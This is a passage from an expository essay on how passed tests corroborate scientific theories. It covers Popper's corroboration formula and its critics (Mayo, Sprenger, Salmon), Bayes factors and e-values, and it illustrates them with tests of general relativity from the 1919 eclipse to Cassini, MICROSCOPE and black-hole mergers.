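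Earlier results had suggested that the two problems might be easier than they looked. About *n* ln² *n* comparisons are enough to solve 3SUM, not counting the work of choosing which comparisons to make. Given a suitable proof that no three numbers add up to zero, a computer can check it in about *n*^1.5 steps. Theorists know of no comparable shortcuts for CNF-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. A related hypothesis is that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case than trying all the assignments. Alman and Vassilevska Williams take the lack of shortcuts as a sign that refuting this hypothesis may require other techniques.

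They also could not extend their improvement to k-SUM, which asks whether any *k* of the numbers add up to zero, where *k* is at least 4. They thought one good reason for the lack of progress was that nobody knew a useful way to reduce k-SUM to smaller cases of itself. Six weeks later, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and used a similar approach to refute the k-SUM hypothesis for every odd *k*.

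## General relativity: what makes one passed test count for more than another

Physicists can test a theory of gravity but cannot prove it. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. Physicists have tested it with starlight, radio signals, falling metal and colliding black holes, and none of these tests has refuted it. Some of the passed tests are much stronger evidence than others. A passed test counts for more if a rival theory predicted a different result and the measurement was precise enough to tell the two predictions apart.

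### The eclipse of 1919

The Sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars close to the Sun in the sky appear slightly farther from it than they otherwise would. In 1919, astronomers could photograph such stars only during a total eclipse. General relativity predicts a shift of 1.75 arcseconds for a star at the Sun's edge, about a thousandth of the Sun's apparent width.

Einstein had predicted half as much in 1911, using the equivalence principle, which holds that all bodies fall the same way, whatever they are made of. The other half comes from the curvature of space. Astronomers called the smaller figure, 0.87 arcseconds, the Newtonian value. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* says the name is justified, because in 1804 Johann Georg von Soldner published a similar figure based only on Newtonian physics.

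*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) describes two British expeditions to find out whether the shift was 0, 0.87 or 1.75. One went to Sobral in Brazil and the other to Príncipe, an island off West Africa. They compared photographs of stars near the eclipsed sun with photographs of the same stars at night. Einstein's theory had no constant that anyone could adjust to change its prediction of 1.75, so a reliable result near 0 or 0.87 would have refuted it.

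| Telescope | Usable plates | Shift at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Standard errors from 1.75 | Standard errors from 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Príncipe, astrograph | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The original report gave smaller errors, 0.12 and 0.30, because it used the "probable error", a range that should contain half of all results. The table uses the standard errors calculated by Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*.

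If the errors follow a bell curve, the result from Príncipe is less than four times as probable under Einstein's prediction as under the Newtonian one, while the result from the 4-inch telescope is about 80 million times as probable. Nearly all the evidence therefore came from the 4-inch telescope, although the Príncipe result was closer to Einstein's prediction. This calculation includes only errors the astronomers knew about, and Dyson did not rule out an unknown error until an eclipse in 1922 had given a similar result.

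A third telescope, an astrograph at Sobral, took 16 plates, but its images were out of focus during the eclipse. The team calculated a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds from these plates by assuming that the fault had changed the scale of the pictures, and 1.52 by assuming that it had only distorted the images. They set the plates aside. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the plates were as good as those from Príncipe, and that Eddington had been biased in Einstein's favour.

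The charge is serious, because a theory can pass any test if its supporters discard the results that disagree with it. But Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found that Earman and Glymour had confused two kinds of error. They had compared the scatter of the individual Sobral results, 0.48 arcseconds, with the total uncertainty of the Príncipe average, about 0.45. The scatter at Príncipe was only 0.22. Even when Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody included the discarded plates, every standard way of weighting the data gave a shift slightly above Einstein's value. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) adds that Dyson, who did not share Eddington's bias, made the decision with Davidson to discard the plates. Davidson had operated the telescope and judged it untrustworthy before anyone analysed the data.

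The eclipse observations did not test the whole theory. Einstein had also predicted that the Sun's gravity would make its light slightly redder, and observations at the time had not confirmed this. Dyson and colleagues wrote that if the disagreement with observations was final, the theory would need considerable changes. Astronomers did not measure the effect unambiguously until the 1960s.

### Ravens and shoes

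In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel described a puzzle about favourable instances. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". If a black raven supports the first statement, a white shoe should support the second, and therefore the first as well, even though looking at shoes seems a poor way to study ravens.

The puzzle is easier to solve if we ask how the observer chose the object. Suppose there are ten million ravens, of which 1 per cent are white, and a trillion things that are not black. Someone who picks a raven at random has a one in 100 chance of refuting the claim that all ravens are black. Someone who picks a non-black thing at random has a one in ten million chance, so a white shoe found this way is very weak evidence for the claim. Someone who picks from a cupboard that contains only shoes has no chance of refuting it.

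A black raven may not support the claim that all ravens are black. If a collector takes only black birds and then checks which are ravens, even a thousand black ravens are no evidence for the claim, because the collector could never have found a white one. Popper similarly notes that instances fitting any universal law can be found almost everywhere, and he counts an instance as support only if it results from a sincere attempt to refute the law. A falling apple fits general relativity and Newton's theory equally well.

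### Severity, number and repetition

Popper says that a theory's corroboration depends more on how severe its tests were than on how many it has passed. He compares "all crows are black" with the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron. People have seen black crows far more often than they have measured the charge, but Popper thinks Millikan's value is better corroborated because it is so precise that almost any other result would have contradicted it. Fortune-tellers, by contrast, make predictions so vague that they are likely to come true anyway.

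He also says that the first few passes count for much more than later ones, unless the later tests are in a new field. To see why, suppose a true theory always passes a certain kind of test, while a false one is equally likely to have an error that makes it fail nine times out of ten or one that lets it pass every time. The first pass multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 1.82, the second by 1.09 and the third by 1.01. However often scientists repeat the test, they cannot quite double the odds, because they need a different kind of test to detect the second kind of error.

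### Ranking theories by what they forbid

Popper argues that bolder theories can be better corroborated because they rule out more and so can be tested more severely. "Light bends by 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge" rules out everything that "light bends near the Sun" rules out, and much more. It is also less likely to be true by luck. Popper therefore objects to the view, which he attributes to John Maynard Keynes, that scientists should look for the most probable hypotheses, since the surest way for a scientist to be right is to claim almost nothing.

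Popper can't rank theories by counting the results they forbid, because a universal theory forbids infinitely many. Instead, he ranks one theory above another if it forbids everything the other forbids and something more. He gives four possible laws as an example:

- All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles.
- All planets move in circles.
- All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses.
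- All planets move in ellipses.

A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so the first law implies the other three and is the easiest to refute. The last follows from each of the others and is the hardest to refute. But Popper's method cannot rank the second and third. A planet with an elongated elliptical orbit would refute the second law but not the third, and a comet with an egg-shaped orbit would refute the third but not the second.

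Many pairs of rival theories can't be ranked by testability this way, because each theory forbids some results that the other allows. A shift of 0.87 arcseconds, for example, would have contradicted Einstein's theory but not the Newtonian calculation, and a shift of 1.75 would have done the reverse. Popper later devised a numerical measure of corroboration that was meant to allow such comparisons.

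### Cassini's radio signals

Physicists describe the bending of light with a number called γ (gamma), which is 1 in general relativity and 0 in Newtonian gravity. The shift at the Sun's edge is 1.75 × (1 + γ)/2 arcseconds, so the 4-inch telescope's result corresponds to a γ of 1.26, with an error of 0.21. In 2002 Bruno Bertotti and his colleagues measured γ about 9,000 times more precisely, using radio signals sent to the Cassini spacecraft and back as it flew to Saturn.

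The signals passed close to the Sun, whose gravity delays them as well as bending them. Bertotti, Iess and Tortora, in *A test of general relativity using radio links with the Cassini spacecraft* (2003), give the extra time for a round trip as

Δ*t* = 2(1 + γ)(*GM*/*c*³) ln(4*r*₁*r*₂/*b*²).

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass and *c* is the speed of light. *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances of the Earth and the spacecraft from the Sun, and *b* is how close the signal comes to the Sun's centre. At the closest approach, the delay is about 260 microseconds in a journey of two hours and twenty minutes. If γ were 0, the delay would be half as long.

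As the Earth moved, *b* changed and so did the delay. The team measured the resulting shift in the signal's frequency, which was up to six parts in ten billion. Hot gas around the Sun also disturbs radio waves, but by an amount that depends on their frequency, so the team used several frequencies to cancel the disturbance. They also had to allow for the spacecraft's heat, which pushed it very slightly towards the Earth.

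The result was γ = 1 + (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵, which agrees with general relativity. *Improved Test of General Relativity with Radio Doppler Data* (Anderson, Lau and Giampieri, 2003) analysed Cassini data from the same period and also found no deviation, with an error about twice as large.

A reliable measurement of γ as 0.9995 would have refuted general relativity. Earlier experiments, which were accurate to about 0.1 per cent, could not have distinguished that value from 1, but it is more than 20 standard errors from Cassini's result. Cassini therefore excluded many rival theories that had survived earlier tests, especially those in which an additional field contributes to gravity. Some models of the early universe suggest that γ is below 1 by 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, and Cassini was barely precise enough to test the upper end of that range.

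### Titanium and platinum in orbit

The French satellite MICROSCOPE tested the equivalence principle from 2016 to 2018. It carried a hollow cylinder of titanium alloy and another of platinum alloy, one inside the other. Electrical forces held them in place as they fell around the Earth. If one metal had fallen faster, the satellite would have needed a different force to hold it.

Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022), in *MICROSCOPE mission*, report that the difference between the two accelerations, divided by their average, was −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a statistical error of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and a systematic error of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The combined error is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. If two objects fell side by side for a day with the acceleration at the Earth's surface, a difference as large as the combined error would leave them a tenth of a millimetre apart after 37 million kilometres.

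A second pair of cylinders, both platinum alloy, served as a control. A clear difference between titanium and platinum, with none between the two platinum cylinders, would have refuted the equivalence principle or revealed a new force. In either case, general relativity would have needed at least an addition. The team also put artificial violations into the data and checked that their analysis found them, which showed that it would not have hidden a real one.

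The result excluded theories in which a new force, strong enough for MICROSCOPE to detect, acts differently on titanium and platinum. But it was not evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's, because Newton's theory, with its usual assumption that gravitational mass equals inertial mass, also implies that all bodies fall at the same rate. The 1919 plates were far less precise but much more useful for deciding between those two theories.

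### Colliding black holes

When two black holes merge, they send out gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. The new black hole then vibrates briefly, like a struck bell. According to general relativity, the frequencies of its tones and how quickly they fade depend only on its mass and spin. Physicists can therefore calculate the mass and spin from one tone, predict the others and check whether they match.

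On 14 January 2025 the LIGO detectors in the United States recorded the clearest signal so far, from the merger of two black holes of about 34 and 32 times the Sun's mass. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025), by the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, reports a second tone whose frequency agreed with the prediction to within about 30 per cent. In another analysis, which assumed that the theory is correct up to the merger, the main tone was 2 per cent above the predicted frequency, give or take 2 percentage points. A second tone at twice the predicted frequency would have been evidence against general relativity, or at least against the assumption that the merger produced an ordinary rotating black hole.

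The signal also agreed with a law that Stephen Hawking derived from general relativity under certain conditions: the total surface area of black holes' horizons, the boundaries within which nothing can escape, never decreases. According to *GW250114* (2025), the final area was very probably larger than the two original areas combined. A smaller area would have refuted the theory or one of Hawking's conditions. But this law rules out much less than the full theory does. For black holes that don't rotate, the area is proportional to the square of the mass, so black holes of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses would break the law only if they merged into one of less than 46.5 solar masses. The full theory predicts the final mass much more exactly.

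This single signal tested the main tone's frequency and fading about twice as strictly as 17 earlier signals combined, which illustrates Popper's point that the severity of tests matters more than their number. The combined results were in mild tension with the theory, whose prediction lay at the edge of the region containing the most probable 85 per cent of values. A true theory would do at least this badly about 15 per cent of the time, and the collaborations list several possible causes of the tension, including irregular noise in the detectors. The clearer single signal showed no such tension.

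*GWTC-4.0* (2026) applied four general tests to 91 signals and found no evidence of a deviation from general relativity. One test subtracts the predicted signal from the data and checks whether the remainder looks like noise. A remainder clearly unlike noise would have counted against the theory or the approximations used to calculate the signal.

### Mayo's severity

Deborah Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, accepts Popper's idea that only severe tests provide support, but argues that he could not justify calling any test severe. Under her severity principle, data are evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Popper required instead that the theory fit the result and that no existing rival predict it. But a rival that no one has thought of yet may fit equally well, so a result that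 meets Popper's conditions could still be likely even if the theory is false.

Deborah Mayo's *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018) also objects to Popper's advice to prefer the theory that has best survived criticism. The first theory anyone proposes about a phenomenon is automatically the best tested so far, even if nobody has tested it much. Popper added that the tests must be sincere attempts at refutation, but a sincere tester may still use a poor test. Mayo argues that he could not require more than sincerity without admitting that some methods are reliable, which would be the kind of inductive claim he wanted to avoid.

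Mayo uses statistics to calculate severity. Suppose an experiment measures an effect with a standard error of 1, and the result is 0.4. If the effect were exactly 2, a result above 0.4 would occur 95 per cent of the time, and if the effect were larger, even more often. The experiment would therefore very probably have given a higher result if the effect were larger than 2, so the claim "the effect is at most 2" has passed with severity 0.95.

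| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| The effect is at most 0 | 0.34 |
| The effect is at most 0.5 | 0.54 |
| The effect is at most 1 | 0.73 |
| The effect is at most 2 | 0.95 |
| The effect is at most 3 | 0.995 |

The result is close to zero. It is good evidence that the effect is no larger than 2, but poor evidence that it is at most 0.5, let alone exactly zero. Tests can therefore give evidence that any error is no larger than a given size, as the rule of three does for failure rates. The figures describe how well the experiment tested each claim, and Mayo does not treat them as probabilities that the claims are true. A Bayesian who started by treating all effect sizes as equally likely would calculate the same numbers but interpret them as probabilities.

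For Cassini, the claim that γ is no more than 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ below 1 passes with severity 0.98. The severity is only 0.83 for the claim that γ is no more than one millionth below 1, and only 0.19 for the claim that it is no more than one millionth above 1.

Mayo's criticism of "best tested so far" is convincing, and her severity calculation shows which part of a theory an experiment has tested. But the calculation is only as reliable as the standard error used in it. With the errors first stated for OPERA, the false claim that neutrinos arrived at least 40 nanoseconds early had a severity of about 0.98. Mayo's method therefore also requires scientists to test the assumptions behind an experiment.

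### Rivals with the same record

Popper points out that if two theories differ by less than scientists can measure, no experiment can decide between them until the measurements improve. Brans–Dicke theory, which Carl Brans and Robert Dicke proposed in 1961, is an example. It adds to general relativity a field that makes the strength of gravity vary from place to place. A constant, ω (omega), determines how weak the field's effect is, and

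γ = (1 + ω)/(2 + ω).

As ω increases, γ approaches 1 and the theory's predictions for the solar system approach Einstein's.

| Theory | 1 − γ | Shift at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Standard errors from Cassini's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brans–Dicke, ω = 5 | 0.14 | 1.625 | 6,200 |
| Brans–Dicke, ω = 500 | 0.002 | 1.748 | 88 |
| Brans–Dicke, ω = 40,000 | 0.000025 | 1.74998 | 2.0 |
| Brans–Dicke, ω = 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.749999 | 0.96 |
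| General relativity | 0 | 1.75 | 0.91 |

The 1919 plates could not distinguish the version with ω = 500 from general relativity, but Cassini's test excluded that version. The version with ω = 1,000,000 passes Cassini's test too. The result favours general relativity over it by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, so the test supports both theories almost equally.

The other two experiments do not help distinguish general relativity from Brans–Dicke theory. Brans–Dicke theory also implies that titanium and platinum fall alike, so it passes MICROSCOPE's test whatever the value of ω. It also allows the same rotating black holes as general relativity, and in ordinary conditions two merging black holes would give the same signal in both theories. If all 91 signals come from black holes, they can't exclude even the version with ω = 5.

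Popper's ranking gives general relativity an advantage over Brans–Dicke theory if ω can have any value. A γ of 0.9 would refute general relativity, but a supporter of Brans–Dicke theory could accommodate it by setting ω to 8. The advantage disappears if the supporter fixes ω at a million in advance, because each theory then forbids the exact value of γ that the other predicts. An experiment with an error of 3 × 10⁻⁷ could distinguish these two predictions, but if ω were fixed at a hundred million, the predictions would be too close for that experiment to distinguish.

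## Popper's formula for degree of corroboration and its critics

In 1934 Popper thought that nobody could put a number on how well a theory had stood up to its tests. He later changed his mind, and in 1954 he proposed a formula for the degree to which a result *e* corroborates a hypothesis *h*. In its simpler version, it is

C(*h*, *e*) = [p(*e*|*h*) − p(*e*)] / [p(*e*) + p(*e*|*h*) − p(*h* and *e*)].

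Here p(*h*) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, p(*e*|*h*) is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, and p(*e*) is the probability of the result whether or not the hypothesis is true. The numerator is positive if the hypothesis makes the result more likely. The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. Its last term, the probability that *h* and *e* are both true, equals p(*h*) × p(*e*|*h*). This term raises the positive scores of more probable hypotheses, which later caused problems for the formula.

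Suppose a theory has a prior probability of 0.2 and is certain to pass a test if it is true. If a false theory would pass half the time, p(*e*) is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and

C = (1 − 0.6) / (0.6 + 1 − 0.2) = 0.29.

If a false theory would pass only 5 per cent of the time, p(*e*) is 0.24 and C is 0.76/1.04 = 0.73. If the theory fails either test, p(*e*|*h*) is 0 for the result that occurred, so C is −p(*e*)/p(*e*) = −1.

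Popper considered the exact formula unimportant. He cared about the conditions it met, and these are the main ones:

- The score is positive if the result supports the hypothesis, zero if the two are independent, and negative if the result counts against it.
- A refuted hypothesis scores −1.
- No hypothesis can score more than 1 − p(*h*), which Popper used as a measure of its content. The limit in the example is 0.8. A statement that is true whatever happens always scores 0.
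- If two hypotheses start out equally probable, the one with the higher posterior probability scores higher.
- If a hypothesis implies the result, its score is higher the more surprising the result is, and also higher the more probable the hypothesis is.

The formula also penalises vague reports. Popper compares two reports about a coin that may be fair: between 37 and 63 heads in 100 tosses, and within 1,350 of 500,000 heads in a million. A fair coin would produce either result with probability 0.993. But the first report covers 27 per cent of the possible proportions of heads and the second only 0.27 per cent, and Popper uses these figures for p(*e*). The hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair then scores 0.57 on the first report and 0.995 on the second. (Popper printed 0.76 for the first, apparently because he forgot to double the margin of 13.5 per cent.)

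### Why Popper rejected posterior probability

Suppose someone rolls a die and tells us only that the number is even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of a number other than six falls from 5/6 to 2/3. This information supports "six" and counts against "not six", but "not six" still has the higher posterior probability. Popper concludes that posterior probability cannot measure support. His formula gives 0.375 for "six" and −0.18 for "not six".

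Bayesians can accept this conclusion because they can distinguish the probability of a claim from the change that a piece of evidence makes to that probability. Rudolf Carnap, the main target of Popper's criticism, drew this distinction himself in 1962. A gambler would use the probability to decide whether to bet on a six, and the change to judge how strongly a piece of news supports that outcome.

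Popper's more important objection was that scientists want theories with a lot of content, and the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to have any whole-number value from 1 to 10. An instrument shows the right value 91 per cent of the time and each of the nine wrong values 1 per cent of the time. The instrument shows 7.

| Claim | Prior | Posterior | Corroboration |
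|---|---|---|---|
| The value is 7 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| The value is between 6 and 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The vague claim must be at least as probable as the precise one, because it is true whenever the precise one is. Popper's formula gives a higher score to the precise claim, but so does the likelihood ratio, which is 91 for the precise claim and 19 for the vague one. A Bayesian can also value content separately from probability and choose to work on a theory that is less likely to be true but would explain more.

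Popper also describes a "paradox of ideal evidence". Before anyone has tossed a certain coin, the probability that it will land heads is one half. After a million tosses, half of them heads, the probability is still one half, so the tosses seem to have been irrelevant. But they did change other predictions. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of two heads in a row was 1/3, because a first head would have been evidence that the coin favours heads. After the million tosses, it is almost exactly 1/4. The tosses changed how probable each possible bias was, but not the average bias.

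### Laws with a probability of zero

Popper also argued that every universal law has a probability of zero, so evidence cannot make one law more probable than another. He treated "all swans are white" as an endless list of statements about individual swans. If each has a probability of 0.99 and they are independent, the probability that the first *n* are all true is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If instead every proportion of white swans among *n* swans is equally likely, the probability that all are white is 1/(*n* + 1), which also approaches zero. Popper thought logic alone required independence, because anyone who lets one white swan raise the probability of the next has assumed a connection between them.

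His formula still works when p(*h*) is zero. The usual definition of p(*e*|*h*) then becomes 0/0, so Popper devised new axioms for probability that give p(*e*|*h*) a value. If a law implies the result of each of *n* tests and passes them all, and p(*e*) is 1/(*n* + 1), the law scores *n*/(*n* + 2). That is 0.83 after 10 tests and 0.998 after 1,000. The score approaches 1 as the number of tests grows, although the probability of the law stays at zero.

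Bayesians reply that independence is a strong assumption too. Someone who adopts it is certain in advance that observed swans provide no evidence about the rest, and no observation can change that. A small positive prior leaves the question open. If a law starts with a probability of one in a million and passes five independent tests, each of which a false law would pass 5 per cent of the time, its odds rise by a factor of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, and its probability reaches 0.76.

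Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had suggested in 1921 how infinitely many laws could all have positive priors. Scientists could list the laws from the simplest to the most complicated and give them probabilities that add up to no more than 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Popper objected that a simple law is often a special case of a complicated one, and so cannot be more probable. For example, "all planets move in circles" implies "all planets move in ellipses". A Bayesian can avoid this by comparing circles with ellipses that are not circles. Popper answered that non-circular ellipses must be more probable because there are more of them. But that follows only if each possible orbit is equally probable, and Wrinch and Jeffreys gave simpler orbits more weight.

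Carnap accepted that laws have zero probability in an infinite universe, but thought that scientists could make predictions without them. An engineer only needs the law of gravitation to hold for one bridge over a century, and the claim that it will can be highly probable even if the law has zero probability. Popper replied that scientists also want to explain the world, which they can't do without laws.

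### Does the formula favour bold theories?

Popper wanted bold theories to be capable of higher corroboration. But Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, points out that if p(*e*|*h*) and p(*e*) stay the same, a positive score on Popper's formula rises with p(*h*), so when two theories predict a result equally well, the bolder, less probable one always scores lower.

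The objection depends on what stays the same. In the following table, the theory is certain to pass.

| Prior probability of the theory | Score if p(*e*) is always 0.24 | Score if a false theory always passes 5 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the bolder theory scores higher, as Popper wanted. This column applies when the theories pass different but equally severe tests. But when two rival theories are compared on the same result, p(*e*) is the same for both, so the middle column applies and Sprenger is right.

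Popper had a good reason to accept the pattern in the middle column, because it lowers a theory's score when someone adds an irrelevant, untested claim. Suppose a physicist adds to the wave theory of light the claim that the chicken came before the egg, Sprenger's example of an irrelevant addition. The combined theory is bolder and predicts the same interference pattern, but nobody has tested the addition. If the original theory has a prior of 0.2 and the addition has a probability of 0.5, the combined theory has a prior of 0.1, and its score falls from 0.73 to 0.67. Popper rejected a simpler measure, the logarithm of p(*e*|*h*)/p(*e*), partly because it would give both theories the same score.

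### Sprenger's two impossibility results

Two proofs by Sprenger show that the problem extends beyond Popper's formula. Both concern measures that depend only on p(*h*), p(*e*) and p(*e*|*h*). Sprenger wants such a measure to reward informativeness at least sometimes. There should be at least one case where two hypotheses raise a result's probability to the same level and the less probable hypothesis scores at least as high as the other. A stronger version requires it to score higher.

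The first result is that this requirement conflicts with a rule about prediction. The rule says that, of two mutually exclusive hypotheses, the first must score higher if the evidence is at least as probable when the first is true as when the second is true, and no more probable when the first is false than when the second is false, as long as the probabilities differ in at least one of these comparisons.

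An example shows why they conflict. Two mutually exclusive hypotheses, A and B, have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Each implies the result, and if both are false the result has a probability of 0.1. If A is false, B may still be true, and the probability of the result is 0.16/0.7, or 0.23. If B is false, the more probable A may still be true, and the probability of the result is 0.36/0.9, or 0.40. The rule therefore requires A to score higher. The same reasoning applies whenever two mutually exclusive hypotheses predict a result equally well, so the less probable one can never score as high.

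The 2015 proof has a gap because it assumes that two hypotheses with the required probabilities can always be mutually exclusive. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and each implies a result with a probability of 0.35, they must overlap, since otherwise the result would have a probability of at least 0.5. The rule covers only mutually exclusive hypotheses, so a measure could give the less probable one a higher score when the hypotheses overlap without breaking the rule. The gap closes if the rule also applies to overlapping hypotheses, as in the philosopher James Joyce's original version.

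The second result uses the stronger requirement and two other conditions. Irrelevant evidence must not change a score, and adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis that implies the evidence must not raise its score. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.4, or 0.8 if the hypothesis is true. If the scientist also tosses a coin and adds "heads" to the evidence, this halves both probabilities, but the score must stay the same. The score can therefore depend only on the ratio of these probabilities and on p(*h*), so 0.5 and 1 must give the same score as 0.4 and 0.8. Every case can be converted in this way into one in which the hypothesis implies the evidence. The less probable hypothesis then has the same three probabilities as the other hypothesis with an irrelevant claim added, so it cannot score higher.

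Sprenger considers four responses: dropping one of the conditions, dividing corroboration into several concepts, giving up on measuring it, or using more than these three probabilities. He prefers the last. Measures that use only these three compare a hypothesis with its negation, which combines every alternative. But if a coin lands heads in 53 per cent of tosses, the case for its being fair should not depend on how badly the hypothesis that it lands heads 99 per cent of the time predicted that result. Sprenger suggests comparing a hypothesis with separate alternatives, perhaps with whichever of them predicted best, but leaves the details to later work.

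Dropping the informativeness requirement seems better than he allows. He thinks corroboration would then be no different from ordinary support. But when the instrument showed 7, the precise claim scored much higher than the vague one, because it had made that reading more probable. Content can therefore raise a theory's score by making a successful prediction more precise. The results rule out a higher score for content that made no difference to the prediction, and a theory shouldn't get credit for that content until someone tests it.

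### Past performance and future use

Popper called a theory's degree of corroboration a report on its past performance and said it could not be used to predict future performance. In 1974 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that people use theories to decide what to do. If surviving severe tests does not make a law more likely to survive the next one, Putnam argued, people have no reason to act on it.

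In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) develops the same objection. Observations describe the past, so a prediction also needs a general theory, and infinitely many theories fit the observations. Suppose climbers have often hung 100 kilograms from a rope. "The rope always holds 100 kilograms" has passed all their tests, but so has "the rope holds 100 kilograms until midnight tonight and breaks after that". The climbers need a reason to plan tomorrow's climb using the first theory.

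Popper answered that we should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that any theory is reliable. But we have to choose, and he thought it rational to choose the best-tested theory because nothing is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon replied that if no method gives any reason to expect true predictions, people could defend trusting fortune cookies in the same way. John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, argued that someone who has to act has nothing else to go on. Salmon pointed out that they could toss a coin or choose the theory with fewer letters. Even if those methods are irrational, it does not follow that using corroboration is rational.

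Popper also suggested starting with the proposed action instead of the theory. People should criticise a proposal using the best-tested theories they have, and adopt it if it survives. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper (2010)* applies this to aircraft. Engineers reject designs that conflict with the best theories of aerodynamics, test parts in wind tunnels, and fit flight recorders to find out what went wrong after a failure. This describes good engineering, but it doesn't answer Salmon's question of why well-tested theories are the right ones to use when criticising a design.

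David Miller, once Popper's research assistant, gave a more radical answer in *Critical Rationalism* (1994). He denies that a rational decision needs supporting reasons. Passengers need an aircraft that flies, he argues, and a justification for expecting it to fly would not help keep it in the air. In his view, a decision is a conjecture like any other, and people act rationally if they look for faults in it and drop it if they find any.

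Miller is right that a justification doesn't make a prediction true, and nobody has found a way to argue from past to future without assuming something about how they are connected. But the climbers must choose before they know what will happen, and his account gives them no reason to think they will be safer relying on the first theory than on the second. They can criticise the second for not explaining why midnight matters, but unless nature is usually regular, that gives them no more reason to expect the rope to hold tomorrow.

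Popper's formula has the same difficulty. Both theories about the rope imply all the results so far, and p(*e*) is the same for both, so their scores can differ only if p(*h*) differs. If both have zero prior probability, they tie. The ordinary theory scores higher only if we assign it a higher prior.

Popper wrote that he shared a "metaphysical faith" in the regularity of the world, and that practical action was hardly conceivable without it. Salmon suspects that Popper's advice about action depended on this faith. If it did, corroboration can guide action, but only together with an assumption about the future. Bayesians also need such an assumption, which they state when they choose their priors.

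### Bayes factors, weight of evidence and e-values

The best-known alternative to Popper's formula is the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses. If a hypothesis has several versions, its likelihood is an average of theirs. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, preferred the logarithm of the Bayes factor, called the weight of evidence. Good and Turing measured it in decibans, multiplying the base-10 logarithm by ten.

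An e-value is the result of a bet against a hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets at odds that would give no expected profit if the hypothesis were true. A large final sum is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang set out the theory in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025).

The table applies each measure to the theory with a prior of 0.2. The failure column is the same for both tests.

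| Measure | Passes the lax test | Passes the severe test | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper's corroboration | 0.29 | 0.73 | −1 |
| Posterior probability | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Bayes factor for the theory | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Weight of evidence (decibans) | 3 | 13 | minus infinity |
| E-value against the theory | 0.5 | 0.05 | unlimited |
| E-value against "the theory is false" | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The last four rows don't depend on the prior, and they make it easy to combine independent tests. Two passes in the lax test give a Bayes factor of 2 × 2 = 4 and a weight of 3 + 3 = 6 decibans. Popper's score rises from 0.29 to 0.50, but calculating the second figure from the first requires knowing the prior.

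A low e-value against a theory is not in itself evidence for the theory, since the gambler may have bet badly. To find evidence for the theory, someone has to bet against the claim that it is false, as in the last row. That bet requires a limit on how often a false theory could pass. In the severe test the limit is 5 per cent, so a fair bet on a pass pays 20 times the stake.

E-values are useful when people want to keep testing until they have seen enough. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20, even if the gambler decides along the way when to stop. Ordinary significance tests don't guarantee such a limit unless the researchers plan for this kind of stopping.

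In the 2026 study, the program that turned ordinary language into engineering models succeeded in 604 trials. These results show how the measures differ in practice. A gambler who starts with one unit and bets everything on success each time, at fair odds for a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, multiplies the stake by 1/0.995 with each success. After 604 successes the gambler has about 21 units, which is good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.5 per cent. The same kind of bet against a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or more yields only 1.8 units.

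The Bayes factor for "the program never fails" depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the alternative treats all failure rates from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the factor is 605. If the range is only 0 to 1 per cent, the factor falls to 6.1, and for 0 to 0.1 per cent it is 1.3. These results illustrate Sprenger's complaint about lumping alternatives together. Bayesians can report a factor for each range, but a single factor means little unless they specify the alternative.

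### Which theories each measure can compare

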